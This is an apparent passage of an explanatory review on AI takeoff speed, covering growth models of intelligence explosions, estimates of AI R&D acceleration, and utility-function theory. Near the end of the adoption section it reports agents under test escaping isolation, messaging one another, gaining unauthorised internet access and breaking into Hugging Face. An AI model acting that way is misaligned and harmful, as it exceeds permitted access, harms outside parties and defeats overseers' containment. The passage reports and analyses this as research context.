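These two futures look similar at the start. After one year, A is about 3.0 in the accelerating case and 2.5 in the decelerating one, so someone with rough measurements could easily mistake one for the other.

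A returns ratio above 1 also doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff, because the ratio determines whether progress accelerates, not how fast it starts. In the accelerating case, a thousandfold gain takes about six times as long as the first doubling, so if the first doubling took ten years, the thousandfold gain would take nearly sixty. In the decelerating case, it takes about twenty times as long as the first doubling. But if that doubling took a week, AI would become a thousand times more efficient in about five months, too quickly for most institutions to respond, even though progress slowed throughout.

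### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave a rough calculation of the starting speed alongside his compute-centric model of 2023. He assumed that 20,000 people work on AI software and double its efficiency every two years, so a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. By the time AI could do the work, he assumed, a doubling would take 100 times as much research, or 4 million researcher-years. But training a system takes far more compute than running it, and on his figures a tenth of the compute that trained the first such AI could then run 100 million copies of it.

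Davidson estimated that the next doubling would take about a month. Simple division gives about two weeks, but this assumes that λ is 1. If λ were 0.5, the 100 million copies would be only about 70 times as productive as the original 20,000 people, and the doubling would take nearly three years. Davidson's full model includes a penalty for duplicated effort, and its forecasts depend heavily on the size of that penalty.

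The full model also covered investment, chip design and the period when AI does only part of the work. In Davidson's central forecast, AI took about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and became superintelligent within another year. Some of the inputs soon became outdated. For example, he expected a surge of investment in AI around 2034, but it came much earlier.

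Most of the later papers examine the narrower question of whether better software alone could make progress accelerate, with the supply of chips held fixed. Such an acceleration is called a *software intelligence explosion*, and it is harder to achieve than one in which AI also increases the supply of chips.

### Estimates of the returns ratio

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record how much each update improves its play. Erdil and his colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI converted these improvements into efficiency, meaning how much less computing a new version needs to play equally well, and measured research effort by the number of tests the developers ran each day. Fitting Jones's equation to the data gave a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and a returns ratio of 0.83. The ratio's standard error was 0.15, so a true value above 1 is quite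 possible.

They also tried a shortcut, dividing the 55 per cent annual growth in Stockfish's efficiency by the 23 per cent annual growth in the number of tests. This gives a ratio of 2.4, almost three times the careful estimate. The shortcut assumes steady growth, but Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers added a neural network.

Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress for each of computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing on each subject. The median estimates were all above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. Epoch AI's summary of the work, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, gives more weight to the chess result because the data are better.

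Two papers from Forethought, a research organisation, give more support to the possibility of an explosion. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that the feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model the explosion's size and speed. But both papers draw heavily on 2024 estimates by the Epoch researcher Besiroglu and his colleagues, so they do not independently confirm Epoch's numbers. Ho and Whitfill (2025) produced further estimates for several fields of AI.

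Tadepalli collected the published figures and added his own:

| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | none given | 1–4 |
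| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes from evidence of this kind that diminishing returns would not prevent an explosion, though it warns that the data are limited and the models simplified. That conclusion seems too strong, because most of the ranges include values below 1, even though most of the central values are above it.

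The estimates also share some weaknesses. Tadepalli's figure is the growth rate of efficiency, 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, divided by the growth rate of staff at AI laboratories, 0.86. The same shortcut gave a misleading answer for Stockfish. Staff numbers have also been more than doubling each year, so it is doubtful whether the two rates have had time to stabilize.

It is also unclear which kind of efficiency to measure. The threshold of 1 applies to the efficiency of running AI, because that determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can support, but the computer vision estimates measure the efficiency of training. Tadepalli tries to correct this by using the decline in compute that models need to reach a fixed score on a graduate-level science test. That data covers only a few models over a short period, so he averages it with three training-based estimates. The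 science test alone would have given a ratio of about 1.36 instead of 1.07.

The measure of research effort is uncertain too. Erdil and colleagues point out that counting only researchers ignores the growing amount of compute they use for experiments. If extra compute caused some of the progress, researchers alone caused less of it than the estimates assume. In data for the whole US economy, where the estimated returns ratio is about 0.25, Erdil and colleagues couldn't show with statistical confidence that the number of researchers affected productivity.

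Some developers are planning for this possibility. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's approach in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Citing research on growth models, they find it plausible that automated research will start a runaway feedback loop and leave very little time to react to problems. They separately assume that AI will not jump far ahead without a comparable increase in compute and research effort. So they are preparing for a takeoff that could happen in very little calendar time but would still pass through intermediate systems they could test.

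### Limited compute for experiments

AI companies test new ideas by training models, which takes a lot of compute. If a company had a million times as many AI researchers but the same number of chips, most of the researchers might be waiting to run experiments. Epoch AI notes that software and hardware have historically improved at similar rates, possibly because better hardware lets researchers explore more ideas. The estimates of the returns ratio come from years when the supply of chips was growing quickly, but a software intelligence explosion would happen without that growth.

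The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose research depends equally on compute and labour, both starting at 1, and labour then increases a hundredfold while compute stays the same. If σ is 2, research output rises about thirtyfold. If σ is 0.5, output doesn't quite double, and no amount of extra labour could more than double it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for Jones's equation. If σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still λ > β. If σ is below 1, software alone cannot produce an explosion unless β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as AI improves. They find a negative β implausible, because human researchers alone could then produce an explosion. If σ is exactly 1, the condition is (1 − γ)λ > β, where γ is the weight of compute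 in research. In the accelerating case above, a γ of more than a quarter would turn acceleration into deceleration.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as compute became much cheaper relative to salaries between 2014 and 2024. When they counted raw compute, they found that the companies had shifted towards it strongly enough to imply a σ of 2.58. This would make compute and labour good substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not stop the loop.

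They then counted how many experiments near the scale of the largest models each company could afford. Because the largest models kept growing, such experiments became more expensive even though compute became cheaper. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour can't make up for missing experiments at all.

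So data from the same companies and years support opposite conclusions, and the data are too poor to settle which is right. There are only 27 observations, each of one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third as large as training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. In the second calculation, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. When they calculated the price of compute differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold, although they describe their results as robust to other choices.

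An elasticity just below 1 might not matter for a long time, because the condition for an explosion describes what eventually happens. If σ were 0.9 and labour and compute had equal weight, extra labour could still raise research output about 500-fold before the shortage of compute stopped further growth.

The disagreement depends on whether researchers have to test their ideas at close to full scale. They may have to, because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. But they can sometimes predict the results of a large experiment from much smaller ones. This would not change Whitfill and Wu's conditions if AI researchers were only as good at it as people are, but if they kept getting better, the same chips would provide a growing number of useful experiments. Eth and Davidson also consider a second obstacle, that training a new model takes months, and find possible ways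 around both. For example, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists four possible shortages besides compute for experiments: human labour for tasks that AI can't yet do, compute for running the AI researchers, compute for training models, and data to train them on. Any of these shortages could weaken the feedback from better AI to faster research.

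### Rounds of improvement

Jones's equation treats progress as continuous, so each tiny improvement immediately helps produce the next. In practice, people or AI systems have to design, train and test a new model before it can contribute. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time* and shows that it determines whether the growth curve can become vertical.

A curve can become vertical at some date only if A grows beyond every limit before then. If each round produces a finite improvement, this takes infinitely many rounds, however large the improvements are. Infinitely many rounds can fit before that date only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough that their total is finite.

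If each round takes half as long as the one before, like the intervals in Christiano's picture of an intelligence explosion, infinitely many rounds take a finite amount of time. If the rounds instead take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, they also shrink towards zero, but their total time has no limit, so the curve never becomes vertical. A thousand rounds take about seven and a half years, and a million take about fourteen.

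Ord's theorem states that there is a singularity if and only if the generation times have a finite total and A grows without limit. A singularity can therefore occur even if A increases by only 1 in each generation, provided the generations get shorter quickly enough. If they don't, there is no singularity even if each generation multiplies A by 2^A.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case that meets both conditions. He imagined AI systems that do the research needed to keep Moore's law going and think twice as fast whenever chips become twice as fast. Each doubling then takes half as long as the last, so if the first takes two years, chip speed would become infinite after four. But the time needed to manufacture chips limits this loop, as it would limit Yudkowsky's imaginary chip designers. Ord thinks that every important feedback loop in AI has a similar minimum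 time per cycle. Redesigning the software around a model may take seconds and pretraining months, while replacing the machines that make advanced chips takes decades. The quickest loops affect only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements if nothing else changes.

Growth without a singularity can still be faster than exponential. Suppose A starts at 1 and each six-month round adds A² to it. A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million in two and a half years. With continuous growth, the same rule would make A approach infinity within six months.

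The theorem therefore isn't much reassurance about safety, and Ord doesn't offer it as such. Hardly anyone believed that AI would become infinitely capable, and if AI made research only ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, society would still have to deal with ten years of progress every year. The theorem does show where the continuous equation becomes unreliable. In the accelerating case above, the eighth doubling takes just under three months. If a round of improvement also takes three months, the equation is a poor guide from then on, because it assumes that AI systems benefit from improvements that nobody has finished making.

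Ord expects growth during an intelligence explosion to accelerate while AI shortens the generation time, then settle into a much faster exponential once the generation time reaches its minimum, and finally level off as AI approaches some limit. He recommends that regulators consider requiring AI companies to report their generation times. He also warns that nobody can tell from a stretch of accelerating growth whether a singularity is coming, because that depends on how the process behaves at levels nobody has yet observed.

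### Efficiency and intelligence

The standard model's largest omission is that A measures efficiency, not intelligence. If AI becomes a million times more efficient, its owners can run a million times as many copies, but each copy may be no more intelligent than before. Tadepalli points out that, in this model, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Few people who have managed researchers would believe this. Ord says that the model describes a "labour explosion" and that nobody has yet properly modelled an intelligence explosion.

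Ord treats the efficiency model as something like a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would if that helped more. This is reasonable if AI can already do all the research, as the standard model assumes. Until it can, greater efficiency may achieve much less than the model predicts, because people still have to do the rest.

Tadepalli's own model includes this earlier period. It separates efficiency from capability, which he defines as the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. He assumes that the tasks can only partly substitute for one another, with an elasticity of 0.61. On this assumption, if AI could do half of the tasks, unlimited AI labour would multiply research output by less than six. If AI could do 90 per cent, the limit would be more than 360. Greater capability without greater efficiency is not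 enough either, because the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks.

An explosion therefore requires both capability and efficiency to improve quickly enough. Tadepalli's central estimate of the returns is 3.45 for capability, well above the threshold of 1, and 1.07 for efficiency. When he varied all the inputs across the range of published evidence, both were above 1 in 49 per cent of his simulations. He says this should not be read as the probability of an explosion. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations, and better measurements of it would reduce the uncertainty most. His estimate for capability depends on how quickly the length of the tasks that AI can complete has been growing, and on whether those tasks resemble AI research.

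Even this model treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within a single task, so that one excellent attempt is worth some number of adequate ones. Like the simpler models, it also assumes that λ and β stay constant however advanced AI becomes. The equations include no ceiling, although real systems might reach one because of the limits of neural networks, chips or available data.

Putting intelligence itself into the equation would require a scale for it, and there isn't an agreed one. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo, the standard rating system. Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Some measures can even become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes is infinite once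 it stops making them, even if it has only become perfectly reliable at a narrow set of tasks.

Much recent progress in AI has come from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check automatically. Ord doubts that current methods would succeed where no such check exists, even with unlimited compute, so making them more efficient may not be enough either. An AI system that was superhuman at writing efficient code might still be mediocre at judging which research questions are worth asking.

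## What measurements of AI progress say about takeoff

Growth models describe what would make AI progress accelerate, but researchers need measurements to find out whether it is accelerating. They now have test scores for many generations of models, figures that AI companies publish about their own work, and one detailed outside study of a company. All of this evidence comes from a period in which people still direct most AI research. A fast takeoff would mostly happen later, so the evidence about it is only indirect.

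### Capability trends

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score, which lets people compare models that took different tests. Epoch's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for a change in the pace of progress on four measures of capability. It fits several curves to past results and checks how well each curve predicts results left out of the fit. Three of the measures show strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

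METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's capability by its *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the horizon at first doubled about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three months. If the faster trend continued, by mid-2028 AI could complete research projects that take a person several months.

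These trends are weak evidence about whether AI is speeding up its own development. Both became steeper in 2024, but even in early 2025 studies had not shown that AI made software engineers faster, and one trial found that it slowed them down. The acceleration must have come mostly from something else, and the obvious candidate is a better training method. It is unclear whether people will find another as good.

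Time horizon measurements also become unreliable at about the point where they would be most useful. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached "at least 16 hours". The forecast for mid-2028 therefore extends the trend far beyond what METR can measure reliably.

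A sudden rise in the scores can have several causes. When Anthropic's scores jumped in early 2026, Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that this was a single data point and that Anthropic might just have caught up with its rivals. The company might also have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount, which it couldn't keep doing, or its models might have learned general skills for carrying out long tasks. Todd also considered whether AI had made Anthropic's researchers about three times as fast, but doubted it. A capability chart looks much the same in all these cases, so telling them apart requires information from inside the companies.

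### What the companies report

Anthropic says that AI wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Its R&D Automation Index covers research more broadly, measuring the share of the company's AI research and development that its AI, Claude, "leads", meaning that Claude completes the work with only high-level human supervision. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that this share was 26 per cent in August 2026. Five months earlier it had been 1 per cent.

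OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the system's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention.

Both companies produced these figures themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. A company seeking investors has a reason to make its AI sound productive. Anthropic may also have a reason to understate its figures, because its safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration that would be awkward to cross. The rise from 1 to 26 per cent is too large to dismiss as optimistic rating, but outsiders can learn little from the exact level.

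### Why automation is not acceleration

Suppose a research project is 40 per cent writing code, 30 per cent deciding what to try and 30 per cent waiting for experiments to run. If AI writes all the code instantly, the project takes 60 per cent as long as before, so research becomes about 1.7 times as fast. This large gain happens once, because later AI can't save the same time again. Progress will keep accelerating only if AI takes over more of the remaining work or does it better.

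People can also become the bottleneck. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, Anthropic found that by August 2026 the AI agents its employees direct were working six times as many hours as the employees. Yet the agents spent around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. The share of sessions spent setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 to 22 per cent between autumn 2025 and spring 2026.

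Even complete automation might not sustain acceleration, because of diminishing returns. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues, therefore distinguishes complete automation from *self-sustaining acceleration*, which it defines as acceleration that AI can cause without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs.

They also describe how progress could speed up for a while and then slow again. If running a model involves two processes of equal cost and AI can improve only one of them, it can at most halve the total cost, however good it gets. Some improvements also have a low ceiling. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, better code can at most double the program's speed.

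If AI improved mainly at work that a computer can check, the result could be what the Cunningham paper calls a narrow acceleration. Algorithms would improve faster and faster, but the economy might hardly change.

### An outside study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic let METR study the question for eleven weeks in autumn 2026, giving it access to internal data and scores for unreleased models and letting it interview staff. Anthropic had earlier reported no sustained doubling of its rate of progress that it could attribute to AI.

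METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These figures come from Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster and so had not caused the acceleration. Allowing for other uncertainties, it put the acceleration between 1.3 and 3 times and attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*.

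This disagrees with Anthropic's earlier finding less than it seems. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7. That is less than a doubling, though a doubling is well within the uncertainty. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

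Employees using the best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, yet the company's progress had increased by a factor of only 1.9. The comparison is a little unfair, because the first figure is for one model in October and the second is for a whole year. Even so, it suggests that people overestimate how much AI helps them, that much of the extra work doesn't lead to better models, or both.

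METR's estimate could be too high for two other reasons. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, at which AI has improved fastest, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The result also depends on whether unreleased models are included. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace.

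Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic also removed the analysis behind this conclusion. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying the details could help others go faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

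The study supports one of Christiano's claims against Yudkowsky, that AI would be mediocre at improving AI before it was great at it. But it doesn't show that the rest of the process will be slow, or what would happen if the supply of compute stopped growing. METR found that training compute was still growing, though no faster than before.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and his colleagues tried to estimate whether AI's help with research is strong enough to sustain an acceleration. They derived this condition:

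(g_A / g_R) × ε × 6.5 > 1

The first term, g_A / g_R, is the growth rate of training efficiency divided by that of research effort. This is the usual shortcut for estimating the returns ratio, except that research effort here includes compute as well as people. ε is the proportional increase in research effort from AI that scores one point higher on Epoch's index. The 6.5 is roughly how many points the index rises when training compute, or the efficiency with which developers use it, increases by a factor of 2.7. In other words, each extra point must help research enough to produce at least one more point.

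Cunningham and his colleagues assumed that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes the first term 1. The acceleration then sustains itself if each point adds at least 15 per cent to research effort. To compare AI with this threshold, they used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI's effect on productivity was still close to zero. On these figures, each point added about 9 per cent, because sixteen increases of 9 per cent multiply to about four. They concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough, and they thought even the fourfold figure was too high.

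The conclusion is less certain than the gap between 9 and 15 per cent suggests. One estimate they cite has efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, and 9 per cent would exceed it. The threshold is higher, however, if total research effort is growing much faster than they assumed, and OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

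The figure of 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and AI has been getting more useful. Anthropic's staff reported a sixfold gain from Claude Mythos 5 and, a few months later, a twelvefold gain from a newer internal model. At the original threshold of 15 per cent per point, research effort doubles in about five points. So if it really doubled between those models, the feedback would pass the threshold unless the newer one was more than about five points better. Epoch put the pace of the best models at about 14 points a year in September 2026, so a five-point improvement would normally take about four months. Taken at face value, the reports put the feedback fairly close to the threshold, but we shouldn't take them that way, since the same staff's progress was less than twice as fast.

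### What an intelligence explosion would require

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* takes a similar view of the present. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The paper describes an intelligence explosion as years of progress compressed into months or less. Software alone could cause one only if AI provided a much larger research workforce and that workforce then kept enlarging itself.

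A much larger research workforce looks achievable if AI reaches expert level. The paper estimates that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens, or pieces of text, each day, and that one researcher's daily work is equivalent to about 500,000 tokens. That output would match the work of 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. The calculation assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current models.

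The obstacles in growth models could also stop this workforce from continuing to enlarge itself. If diminishing returns were the only obstacle, the paper's preferred estimates of the returns ratio imply that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. The paper describes the evidence on compute as mixed and offers no direct evidence on how much slow steps such as training runs matter. Data may be less of a problem in AI research than in biology, because an AI system can quickly test whether a change to a program works.

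The estimate of a year and a half assumes a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. This is odd, because λ is supposed to account for duplicated work. Halving both λ and β would leave the returns ratio unchanged, but the tenfold speed-up would then take about 32 months.

The paper gives no probability for an explosion, but it says that one is consistent with the existing evidence and that full automation within a few years deserves to be taken seriously. In May 2026 Clark made a narrower forecast, giving a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 there would be an AI system that could build its own successor without human help.

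### What surveyed experts expect

In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers what would happen within two years of machines matching people at every task. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would by then be vastly better than people at everything, and a 20 per cent chance of explosive technological progress. When AI Impacts asked about thirty years in its 2022 survey, the medians were 60 and 80 per cent. Most respondents evidently thought a dramatic acceleration was likely within thirty years but unlikely within two. They answered before AI could do much research, so their answers don't take account of the current evidence.

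In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a small pilot study published in August 2025, experts gave a median probability of 20 per cent that effective compute, which counts both chips and better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave 8 per cent. Fifteen months later, METR's central estimate for Anthropic was already almost halfway from the old rate to triple that rate, if the index is a fair guide to effective compute. Both groups may therefore have been too cautious, although the estimate covers one company over one year, not the whole industry.

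### Adoption and capability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that this discussion puts too much weight on capability. On their view, AI changes the world only when people build products with it, learn to use them and reorganise their work around them, which takes decades. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the way people worked in them.

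Good evidence from outside the AI companies supports this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten of whom said that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Local opposition also stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a takeoff is very unlikely to be fast by Christiano's test, which uses world output.

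But AI research needs much less adoption than the rest of the economy does. An AI company can use a new model in its own research almost immediately, without waiting for customers or regulators, even if AI spreads slowly through hospitals and law firms. Adoption still causes delays inside the companies, as Anthropic's waiting agents show, but these delays last months rather than decades.

Slow adoption also doesn't protect people from everything that AI can do. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, on cybersecurity tasks. Agents found a way to exchange messages, gained access to the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, although nobody had adopted them for that purpose. Delays can also make some dangers worse. AI might help design both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to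 manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one patient at a time.

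## What it means to describe a goal as a utility function

The speed of takeoff affects how long people would have to respond to a very capable AI, but not what the AI would be trying to do. In the classic argument, the AI maximises a utility function. The term comes from decision theory, where its exact meaning is much weaker than the paperclip maximiser suggests. Someone can accept that an AI has a utility function in this weaker sense and then, without noticing, draw conclusions that require a stronger one.

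### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences a utility function can represent. They began with an agent's preferences between options, some of which are lotteries. In symbols, A ≽ B means that the agent likes A at least as much as B, and A ~ B means that it likes them equally. The lottery pA + (1 − p)C gives A with probability p and C otherwise. The four axioms, as Bowling, Martin and colleagues state them in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), are:

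1. *Completeness*: A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. The agent can compare any two options.
2. *Transitivity*: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Preferences don't go round in circles.
3. *Independence*: for any p between 0 and 1, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you also prefer a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to a coin toss for a banana or chocolate.
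4. *Continuity*: if A ≽ B ≽ C, then for some p, pA + (1 − p)C ~ B. Some gamble between the best and the worst option is exactly as good as the middle one.

By the theorem, preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u with two properties. The first is that A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B). The second is that the utility of a lottery is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. An agent with such preferences always prefers the option with the highest expected utility.

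The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how to work out utilities from preferences. Suppose you like Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. You would be equally happy with Bangkok or with a lottery that gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff has 5 instead, Bangkok must have 4.

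Both scales represent the same preferences, since the second is four times the first plus one. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. Utility scales are like Celsius and Fahrenheit, which differ in their zero point and in the size of a degree. On either utility scale, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. But it means nothing to call one option twice as good as another, or to say that Cardiff has more utility for you than for me.

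Without lotteries, a utility function would only rank outcomes. A paperclip maximiser with utility N, the number of paperclips, and one with utility √N both prefer more paperclips to fewer. But they choose differently between a certain billion paperclips and a 50 per cent chance of three billion, with none otherwise. The first takes the gamble, because the gamble's expected utility is 1.5 billion, compared with one billion for the certain option. The second refuses it, because by its utility function the gamble is worth only about 87 per cent as much as the certain option.

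A utility function is therefore a compact summary of preferences. With 100 outcomes there are 4,950 pairs to compare and infinitely many lotteries, but 100 numbers are enough to determine every choice among them. These numbers are derived from the agent's preferences, and the theorem doesn't imply that the agent calculates anything. It also doesn't restrict which outcomes get high numbers, so a saint and a paperclip maximiser can both satisfy the axioms.

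Sensible agents can also violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as possible while keeping the risk of a crash at 1 per cent or less. Plan A earns 10 with no risk, and plan B earns 20 with a 2 per cent risk, so the company prefers A. Then suppose a coin toss decides whether the company carries out its plan or stays closed for the day. With B, the risk is now 1 per cent and the expected earnings are 10, compared with 5 for A, so the company prefers B. This reversal violates independence, so no utility function represents the company's preferences. Bowling and colleagues show with a similar example that goals with a limit of this kind can violate both independence and continuity.

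Completeness is also disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether an agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. If preferences are judgements, an agent may have no judgement about how these outcomes compare. If preferences are just patterns of choice, they are automatically complete, because an agent facing two options has to end up with one of them. Someone who infers an AI's preferences from its choices alone will therefore find them complete, but this reveals very little about the AI.

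### The circular money pump

The usual defence of the axioms is that agents who violate them can lose money for nothing. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each strongly enough to pay one unit of money for the swap. It owns A and has ten units. It pays one unit to exchange A for C, another to exchange C for B, and a third to exchange B for A. It now owns A again but has only seven units. A trader could repeat this until the agent had no money left.

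*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) defends each of the axioms with an argument of this kind. Its agents know the whole decision problem in advance, because otherwise their losses might show only that they didn't know which offers were coming. This makes the simple pump less convincing, because an agent that saw the third offer coming could refuse the first. Philosophers have since designed pumps that also work on agents with foresight.

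The pump also assumes that owning A at the end is no better than owning A at the start. An agent that enjoyed trading might think the three swaps were worth the three units it paid. Although its preferences between A, B and C look circular, its preferences between whole sequences of events may not be. So we can't say whether its preferences fit a utility function until we decide what the function assigns numbers to.

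### States, histories and actions

A utility function can assign utilities to end states, meaning the way the world is when everything has finished. The paperclip maximiser's function counts the paperclips that exist at the end, however they were made. No function of this kind can describe the circular trader, because it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). Nor can one describe many ordinary values. Someone who cares about keeping promises cares whether a promise was broken along the way, even if the end state is the same.

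Assigning utilities to whole histories, the complete sequences of what an agent observes and does, solves this problem but makes the description fit any behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which credits the point to the AI researcher Rohin Shah, explains that whatever an agent did, its utility function could have ranked that history above every other. One such function gives a history the value 1 if the agent always does what its policy dictates and 0 otherwise. The agent maximises this function whatever its policy is, so we learn nothing about the agent by describing it as a utility maximiser.

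A utility function can also be about the agent's actions alone. Shah's example is a robot that only twitches. A function that gives 1 to the right twitch at each moment and 0 to anything else describes the robot exactly. The robot has no use for money or power, because they can't make its present twitch more correct. But if utility were the total number of twitches the robot ever made, breaking down would lower its utility, and a very capable robot would have a reason to protect its power supply.

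Instrumental convergence therefore depends on what the utility function covers. An agent has a reason to acquire resources if its utility depends on future events that resources could affect. The theorem doesn't establish that its utility depends on such events, because the axioms apply equally well to preferences between end states and preferences between histories.

### Three meanings of "the AI has a utility function"

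A person who claims that an AI has a utility function may mean that one describes its choices, that its designers wrote one in, or that it represents one internally and consults it before acting. These claims can come apart even in simple machines:

| System | Does one describe its choices? | Did designers write one in? | Does it consult one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes: closeness to 68 degrees | No | No |
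| Traditional chess program | Yes: results of games | Yes | Yes |
| Twitching robot | Yes, but only trivially | No | No |
| Language model | Trivially over histories; over outcomes, an open question | No | Unknown |
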